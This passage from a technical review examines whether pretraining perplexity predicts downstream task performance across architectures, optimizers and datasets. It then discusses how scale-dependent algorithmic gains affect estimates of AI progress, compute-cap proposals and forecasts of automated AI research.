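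| Adaptive softmax | 1.982 | 72.9 | 16.7 | 25.6 |
| Lightweight convolution | 1.989 | 63.1 | 14.9 | 24.7 |
| Synthesizer (random) | 2.009 | 54.3 | 10.4 | 26.4 |

Transparent attention adds weighted connections between the layers of the encoder. Its loss was almost identical to that of the ReZero variant, which changes how the network starts training and how it rescales its vectors. But transparent attention scored 16 points lower than ReZero on SuperGLUE. It translated slightly better than the unmodified Transformer, so it can learn a language task from scratch. The design interfered with carrying over what the model had learned in pretraining, but the experiment doesn't show why.

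### Loss as a predictor of ability

Other work from this period also found that pretraining loss can be an unreliable guide to later performance. In *Scale Efficiently* (2021), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues found that a Transformer's fine-tuned quality depended on its shape as well as its size, and that perplexity could be a misleading measure of that quality. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Liu, Xie and colleagues found that models that had reached the best possible loss on simplified datasets still performed differently on downstream tasks, depending on their size, how long they continued training and which training algorithm they used.

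By 2024, researchers were using loss to predict abilities. Du, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that models with the same pretraining loss performed the same on tasks, even when they differed in size and amount of training data. They also found that some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a threshold. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues trained 104 models for *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-training and on Downstream Tasks* and predicted the models' average error across tasks from their loss. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, compared public models from many organisations and found a correlation of about −0.95 between the number of bits a model uses per character of text and its average benchmark score.

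These results don't settle whether loss can rank architectures. The studies by Du and by Gadre each used a single architecture or training setup, and public models differ so much in size and quality that almost any reasonable measure would put them in roughly the right order. Most of the variants in Google's experiment had between 200 and 300 million parameters, so ranking them is a harder test.

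### Different architectures trained on the same text

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, designed a more direct test. They collected over 6,000 checkpoints (saved copies of models at different points in training), including Llama Transformers of 417 million parameters and Mamba models of 420 million that they had trained themselves. For each checkpoint they measured the loss on ordinary text and the loss on tasks, meaning the average penalty for the correct answer when the model has read the question. The two losses followed a curve of the form

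L_task = K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

where E_text and E_task are the lowest losses the models can reach, and K and κ are constants fitted to the data. If two architectures follow the same curve, equal loss on text implies equal loss on the tasks.

Llama and Mamba models trained on the same text followed nearly the same curve. Changing the tokenizer usually made little difference once the losses were in bits per byte, and model size, context length and optimizer settings made even less. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from the Pile shifted it slightly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that developers can choose an architecture for its training efficiency and concentrate on data to improve task performance.

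Two differences help reconcile this with Google's results, where models trained on the same text scored far apart. First, the designs that failed in Google's tests were encoders that combined words by position or only with their neighbours. Mamba is much closer to a Transformer in what it can do, since it selects what to store based on the content of each token. Second, the nine tests in *LLMs on the Line* were mostly short questions about science, common sense and everyday situations, so they barely tested Mamba on retrieving details from long texts, a weakness of recurrent models.

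The study also measured loss on tasks, not accuracy. Mamba never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, but its loss on those questions followed the curve closely. The curve therefore describes how a model's probabilities change, even at sizes where its answers are no better than chance.

Lourie and colleagues extended the test to two Transformer designs that differ in whether they rescale vectors before or after each layer's computation. On easy tasks that small models can partly solve, both designs' accuracy followed the same trend against pretraining loss. They call this a perplexity-capability correspondence and limit it to models with the same pretraining data. An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. The two findings are compatible because a task score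 can change erratically as models grow and still be about the same for two models with equal loss.

Public models provide similar evidence. Thrush and colleagues measured the loss of 90 open models on pages from 9,841 web domains and used those losses to predict how the models would rank on benchmarks. When tested on models left out of the fit, the method worked well for those with unusual architectures, including Mamba, and for the largest and smallest models. It worked less well for models with unusual training data, such as Microsoft's Phi. Many of the other outliers had trained on code, several languages or text written by GPT-4.

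### Equal perplexity from different optimizers

Two copies of one architecture can also reach the same perplexity in different ways. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, trained Transformers of about 160 million parameters with several optimizers, the algorithms that turn error signals into changes to the parameters. They widened the feed-forward layers in steps, from one to eight times the width of the token vectors, and measured how many independent directions the activity in those layers actually used. If λ_i is the variance of the activity along direction i, their measure is

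R = (Σλ_i)²/Σλ_i²

R is 4 when four directions have equal variance, but 1.6 when their variances are 10, 1, 1 and 1, because one direction then accounts for most of the activity.

A model trained for 12,000 steps with AdamW, a standard optimizer, had about the same perplexity as one trained for 6,000 steps with a version of the newer Dion optimizer. With Dion, the number of directions a layer used (R) grew as the 0.50 power of its width, so a layer eight times as wide used about 2.8 times as many. With AdamW the exponent was 0.03, so wider layers used almost no additional directions. AdamW's exponent had been higher after 6,000 steps, at 0.29, so training longer widened the gap.

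So matched perplexity doesn't imply matched internal representations, even within one architecture. R doesn't measure task performance, though, and a model that uses more directions may not be more useful. The result mainly shows that a model's loss doesn't show how the model achieves it, and that comparisons of architectures should use an optimizer suited to each one.

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) gives more direct evidence about task performance. Models in its experiments trained repeatedly on a small dataset, sometimes with DiLoCo, a method in which several copies of a model train separately and regularly combine their updates. The table compares three runs with the same number of optimizer steps by their results on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short scene.

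| Training method | Loss on held-out text | HellaSwag accuracy | HellaSwag bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 sequences per step | 3.091 | 40.7% | 0.898 |
| 1,024 sequences per step | 3.122 | 43.2% | 0.904 |
| 1,024 sequences per step, with DiLoCo | 3.128 | 45.8% | 0.903 |

The order by accuracy is the reverse of the order by loss. DiLoCo beat the better of the two ordinary methods on HellaSwag accuracy by 1.7 to 3.1 points at each of the four training lengths, so its lead isn't just the result of a lucky run. But the model with the lowest loss on ordinary text also had the lowest loss on HellaSwag, so part of the disagreement comes from the difference between loss and accuracy as measures.

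Loss on the correct answer depends only on that answer's probability, while accuracy depends on whether the model gives it a higher probability than the alternatives. The loss can therefore fall while the model's answer becomes wrong, if the probability of a wrong ending rises more than that of the correct one. Accuracy is also noisier, because a small change in probability can change the answer when two endings are almost equally likely. For example, in two shorter ordinary runs with the same number of steps, the one with 1,024 sequences per step had a slightly lower loss than the one with 512, both on held-out text (3.128 against 3.137) and on HellaSwag. But its HellaSwag accuracy was also lower, 39.9% against 40.5%. Min found that accuracy on individual tasks varied considerably between checkpoints, especially for small models, and that bits per byte generally gave smoother trends.

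### Where the mismatches come from

**Averages over easy tokens.** Two models can have similar average loss but differ greatly on the few tokens that resemble what a task requires. LongPPL shows such differences for tokens that depend on distant text.

The choice of test text has a similar effect. Thrush and colleagues calculated how well the loss on each web domain ordered models by their average score on 22 benchmarks, using a scale on which a perfect match would be about 0.33. In a pool of lightly filtered web pages, domains ranged from −0.07 to 0.32, so loss predicted the order almost perfectly on some websites and not at all on others. In a pool already filtered for quality, nearly every domain scored above 0.29. Measuring perplexity on well-chosen text therefore gives a better prediction of task performance for the same models.

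An architecture may lack an operation that a task requires but that ordinary text rarely demands. The random Synthesizer in the Google experiment, for example, replaces self-attention with patterns that don't depend on the words in the text. Its loss was only 0.03 nats higher than the loss of the model with adaptive softmax, which changes only the final step of prediction, but its SuperGLUE score was 19 points lower. A version that added ordinary attention back scored 73.3 on SuperGLUE, above the unmodified Transformer. The random Synthesizer's translation performance barely dropped, and translation has only a single input text. This fits Tay and colleagues' explanation for the failure of convolutions, that models need content-based attention to relate two pieces of text.

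An architecture can also be weak at recall or storage. The linear-time models did poorly at retrieving information from long texts, and a looped model did poorly on factual questions.

**Different training text.** The Korean experiments show how much training data can matter when the architecture, tokenizer and test text stay the same. Shin and colleagues gave each model a few worked examples in its prompt, then asked it to do a new one. The table shows results for answering questions about a passage and for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where guessing scores about 50%.

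| Training text | Tokens | Perplexity | Film reviews | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 150 billion | 120 | 84.6% | 56.2% |
| Blogs | 150 billion | 152 | 83.5% | 50.7% |
| Online communities | 82.5 billion | 171 | 57.8% | 3.1% |
| Question-and-answer site | 27 billion | 188 | 54.7% | 4.9% |
| Public language datasets | 5.9 billion | 226 | 69.9% | 30.2% |

The model trained on online communities had the second-lowest perplexity of the single-source models, but it could hardly use the examples in its prompt. The model trained on a much smaller set of public datasets had a far higher perplexity and did much better. Within a single training run, however, perplexity and task scores improved together. When Shin and colleagues fine-tuned the models instead of prompting them with examples, the differences between them were much smaller. Perplexity may therefore be a better guide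 for developers who plan to fine-tune a model than for those who need it to learn from its prompt.

Architectures are harder to compare when the new model was trained on newer data than its baseline. Olmo Hybrid, for example, was trained on a better data mixture than Olmo 3, so their task scores could have differed even if the two had reached the same loss on a neutral sample of text.

### When perplexity can rank architectures

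Perplexity predicts performance most reliably when the architectures trained on the same text, predict from left to right, and can all look up earlier words by their content. It is also more reliable when the gap in loss is large. Among the Google variants, 16 had a loss at least 0.1 nats above the unmodified Transformer's, and 15 of those scored lower than the Transformer on SuperGLUE. Many of the improvements from hybrids and growing models are only 0.01 to 0.03 nats. Researchers can measure a gap that small, since the losses of Min's models had a standard deviation of at most about 0.003 nats across separately drawn samples of training data. But at that scale, differences in how models perform on particular tasks can easily outweigh the difference in loss.

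For close comparisons, researchers therefore need averages over many tasks, preferably with the loss on correct answers reported beside accuracy. They also need tests that target the differences between the designs, such as long-range retrieval for recurrent models, factual questions for looped models, and tasks that relate two texts for models without attention. An average over short multiple-choice questions could miss weaknesses in all three areas.

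A ranking by perplexity also applies only to the sizes that researchers have tested. When Lourie and colleagues compared their two normalisation designs, the older one, which rescales after each layer, had the higher loss throughout the measured range. When the fitted curves are extended beyond that range, the older design eventually overtakes the newer one if each has its own loss floor, but never does if they share one. The researchers also found the older design harder to tune, so its measured losses may have been further from the best it could reach.

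They recommend checking whether perplexity tracks ability for every new pair of architectures by training small models of both on the same text and plotting their task scores against their pretraining loss. If the points fall on one curve, loss is a fair basis for comparison. The check takes relatively little compute, since a single run with 1 billion parameters uses as much as 64 runs with 134 million or 1,024 runs with 34 million. But small models can show an effect only on easy tasks, so a common curve at these sizes can't rule out a difference in abilities that appear only in larger models.

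## What scale-dependent gains mean for forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters of AI progress usually track how much computation developers use for training and how much they save through better algorithms. They treat the saving as a compute multiplier that grows by a fixed factor every year. But if a new architecture saves more at larger scale, part of that growth comes from larger training runs and would fade if training compute stopped growing.

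### How better algorithms become a yearly multiplier

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who collected published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted the Chinchilla law with one change, replacing model size N and training tokens D with "effective" amounts that grow over time:

N_eff = N·e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(b(Y − Y₀))

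Y is the year of publication, Y₀ a reference year, and a and b the rates of progress. Since compute is proportional to N times D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months (median, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a multiplier of about 2.7 a year, which forecasters often round to three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two to six.

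Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gave a total gain of about 22,000 times. Physical compute grew about a million times over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22 billion times.

In this formula the multiplier depends only on the date. A year of progress helps a run of 10^15 FLOPs as much as a run of 10^25, because better algorithms shift the loss curve sideways without changing its shape. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents changed over time, but these predicted held-out models about as well, so the researchers couldn't tell from their data which was right. They called the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation and noted that no pair of models in their dataset showed a gain that large.

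The assumption matters most for the Transformer. Their formula gave it a fixed proportional advantage in loss, equivalent to 6.6 times the compute at 10^22 FLOPs and 7.2 times at 10^25. With separate slopes for LSTMs and Transformers, the advantage at 10^22 FLOPs is equivalent to hundreds of times the compute.

### Accounting for the gain by experiment

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the factor of 22,000 by measuring individual innovations. They changed one feature of a small Transformer at a time, such as its normalisation or its encoding of word position, and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

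The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from moving from LSTMs to Transformers, gives a factor of 21.7, but the modern Transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM at that loss was only 7.9. Multiplying 7.9 by estimates from other studies for mixtures of experts (2), better data (3) and better tokenizers (1.6) gives a small-scale total of about 76.

The estimate was 3,360 at the budget of a notable 2023 model. This total excludes data and tokenizers because the estimates for them were too uncertain.

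| Change | Multiplier in 2023 | Share of the total, log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla split | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 | 12% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. The first two rows, whose gains depend on scale, make up 88%. The figure of 352 comes from extending fitted lines far beyond the data, so the total could be wrong by roughly a factor of ten in either direction.

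The second row shows that a gain can depend on scale without any change of architecture. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most extra compute (C) on larger models, with model size growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27, whereas Chinchilla splits it almost evenly between the two. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the Chinchilla split barely reduces the compute needed at 10^19 FLOPs, but reduces it by a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 and about 18 at 10^24. They assumed that developers had followed the Kaplan recipe, but for many models this is unknown.

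Their total seems to be 6.5 times smaller than the older figure of 22,000, but it covers 2012 to 2023, while the older figure starts in 2014. Their total works out to a yearly multiplier of 2.1, and the older figure to 3.0.

### The rate depends on the baseline

Suppose a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with 4.1 times as much compute as the year before, the rate at which compute budgets for notable models have grown. Compared with an LSTM, each new model looks more efficient than the last, because the LSTM's loss curve is flatter. Gundlach and colleagues put this apparent efficiency gain at 63% a year, or more than elevenfold over five years. Compared with a dense Transformer, the efficiency multiplier stays at 2.

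The estimate of zero depends on the assumption that mixtures of experts reduce compute by the same factor at every scale. The studies that found that savings grow with scale imply about 5% to 15% a year at this rate of compute growth, still far below 63%.

Both baselines are valid, and they give the same forecast of loss as long as compute keeps growing. With exponents of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, a Transformer trained with compute C matches an LSTM trained with compute proportional to C^1.39. Each 4.1-fold increase in real compute therefore counts as a 7.1-fold increase in LSTM compute, and the extra factor of 1.7 looks like algorithmic progress. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up, uses the same equivalence and treats a better exponent as faster growth in a quantity already in its model. The forecasts differ when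 compute stops growing, because the extra 1.7-fold gains then stop too.

### Why estimates from published models vary so much

Estimates from published models can also be biased because developers choose their budgets after seeing how good their algorithms are. Whitfill (2025) analyzes this bias in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. If developers with better algorithms also train on more data, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data and understates progress. If better algorithms lead developers to use less data, the fit overstates it. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% in a case of the first kind and 93% in a case of the second.

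Whitfill also roughly estimated the size of the error. The estimated rate is the yearly improvement divided by the data exponent β. Ho and colleagues fitted a β of about 0.04, while controlled experiments give about 0.37, so their rate could be about nine times too high.

That correction is probably much too large. Dividing the growth rate by nine would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold, less than the gain measured directly on tiny models. Part of the difference in β must come from the missing loss floor, since fits without a floor give much smaller exponents. Leaving out the floor shrinks the yearly improvement by about the same proportion as β, so the growth rate stays about the same. Ho and colleagues found that adding a floor barely affected their halving time.

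Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 paper, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026 and agreed that the criticism was potentially devastating. Ho's best guess was still higher than before because it includes improvements made after pretraining. It was ten times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher figure, about 60, based on the least compute that any model has used to reach each level of benchmark performance. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, a follow-up from the group behind the LSTM experiments, gives an estimate at the low end.

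| Source | What the estimate covers | Multiplier per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, compared with LSTMs, at 10^16 FLOPs | about 1.3 |
| *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* | Algorithms at fixed data and size | 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, compared with LSTMs, at growing budgets | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss, published models | 2.7 |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10 |
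| MIRI | Benchmark scores, cheapest model at each level | 60 |

These rows measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates. One of them, about 9% a year, covers only the part of the gain that doesn't depend on scale. That figure is too low for progress at a fixed amount of compute because it leaves out the Transformer. A developer who never uses more than 10^16 FLOPs still gains a factor of about seven by switching from LSTMs to Transformers.

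Collecting more published results may not show how the gain varies with scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) had too few starting models at different compute scales to test this.

### Better data against better model recipes

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so progress of ten times a year would make the newer recipe nearly a million times as efficient. Ho's review points out that their architectures don't look different enough to explain such a large gain. Scale-dependence is one explanation, and better training data is another.

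Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, but also noted signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more, such as DeepSeek's compressed attention and the Muon optimizer. Developers now filter web text heavily, pay experts to write examples, and train small models on the output of larger ones. This last method, distillation, can make progress look faster than it is, because estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

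In September 2026, researchers separated the effects of data and model recipe. They took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained combinations of them with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10^19 FLOPs, switching from the oldest data to the newest raised scores as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest, as much as using 3.7 times.

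Those two gains partly overlap. Their product is 44, but the newest recipe and data together improved on the 2019 pair by a factor of only 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap among architectural changes.

The researchers cautioned that the balance might differ in large models. Small models have little capacity, so careful selection of text helps them more, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many recipe changes also exist to keep very large runs stable or affordable, and these save no compute at 10^19 FLOPs. A study that Gundlach and colleagues cite found that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOPs, although the study's own new dataset did better.

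The data result doesn't contradict the 88% figure, because the two cover different periods and use different measures. The data experiment starts in 2019, after the move to Transformers. The LSTM comparison measures loss on a fixed collection of web text, so better choices of training text would barely affect it.

### What small experiments miss

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested whether the gains from individual techniques depend on scale. They trained Transformers of about 50 and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps and measured the gain from each technique. They expected layer normalisation and rotary position encoding to help at every size, and two more efficient forms of attention to help only large models. The table gives compute multipliers relative to their unmodified model.

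| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Normalisation, rotary encoding and faster attention software | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the results fit their two categories, scale-dependent and scale-independent, but the supposedly scale-independent changes lost much of their advantage after the model had only doubled in size. The two more efficient forms of attention improved, but neither reached a multiplier above 1. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the runs stopped far short of convergence. The published losses are also hard to reconcile with the multipliers, because sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified model at the larger size (3.418 against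 3.542), which should have given it a multiplier above 1.

Even so, the table shows how a researcher with a small budget could reject sparse attention and overrate rotary encoding. The Chinchilla split would have been just as easy to miss, since its advantage is almost undetectable at 10^19 FLOPs. Ho's review quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the opposite problem, where ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

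### If compute stops growing

If much of the measured progress comes from using old ideas at larger scale, a limit on compute would slow algorithmic progress as well. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give an extreme version of this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Forecasters usually model capability as A·T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The alternative is

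capability = min(A, T)·T

Here better algorithms help only while A is below T. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 has no effect.

They also give the main objection, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that favour large runs because their compute budgets were growing. If budgets stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that suit small runs, as academic groups already do. We can't tell from history how much they would find, because compute has never stopped growing for long enough to test it.

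Whether algorithmic gains depend on scale matters for proposals to limit AI development. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) discusses a proposed treaty that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOPs. The treaty would also restrict research on algorithms, because its designers assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after five years of research a capped run could match one that would need 243 times as much compute today. At the 1.57 a year found in the experiment on data and recipes, the multiple would be about ten. At the slower rate, the cap would stay effective for longer than its designers assume, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

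Neither rate includes progress after pretraining, however. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models alone was equivalent to using about ten times the pretraining compute. Sanderson and colleagues similarly argue that export controls on chips slow progress but can't stop it. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which used about an eleventh of the GPU-hours of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and performed at least as well. The two models also differed in data and hardware, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of algorithms alone.

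Forethought draws the opposite lesson for plans that let compute grow while restricting algorithmic progress, because an architecture that scales better becomes easier to notice as compute budgets rise. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly that someone would soon find it.

### Developers with more compute

Scale-dependent gains favour developers with large budgets. A hundredfold advantage in compute lowers the reducible loss by 27% with the LSTM's exponent and by 35% with the Transformer's. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that small developers have seen algorithmic progress closer to the pace of hardware improvement.

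Evidence from released models complicates this. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that most progress at the frontier came from a nearly 5,000-fold increase in compute, while algorithms that all developers shared contributed only a factor of 7.5. The largest technical gains were below the frontier, where the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000 times. That figure includes techniques particular to one developer or model, and differences between developers alone accounted for up to a factor of 61. It is also an observational estimate, open to the selection problem that Whitfill described. Small developers may therefore gain a great deal from better data and from techniques that others have already proven at scale, even if they gain less from a steeper slope.

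### Automated AI research

Some forecasters expect AI systems that do AI research to set off a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms make the systems better at research and the systems then find still better algorithms, without additional compute. In the simplest models, progress accelerates if the return to research is above 1, where the return is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

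The assumed yearly rate of progress can decide whether a forecast predicts an explosion. Suppose a forecaster assumes threefold progress a year and calculates a return of 1.2. With the same research effort, tenfold progress would raise the return to 2.5, and 1.6-fold progress would lower it to 0.5. The 1.6-fold rate is more relevant if compute stays fixed, although it leaves out gains from data and post-training. For this reason, Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely, but doesn't rule it out, partly because automated researchers might keep improving data without larger training runs.

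Forethought argues that scale-dependence could also make an intelligence explosion more likely. If each level of compute makes new kinds of algorithm useful, past progress is a poor guide to what researchers would find at 10^32 FLOPs. This is possible, but it supports wider uncertainty more than a higher estimate.

Small experiments could mislead automated researchers too. They could run huge numbers of small tests, but a test at 10^17 FLOPs wouldn't reveal an advantage that appears only at 10^22. There is some evidence that cheap searches run out of easy gains. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than human contributors' progress did.

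By one rough calculation, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. The current estimate is about 9% and rising.
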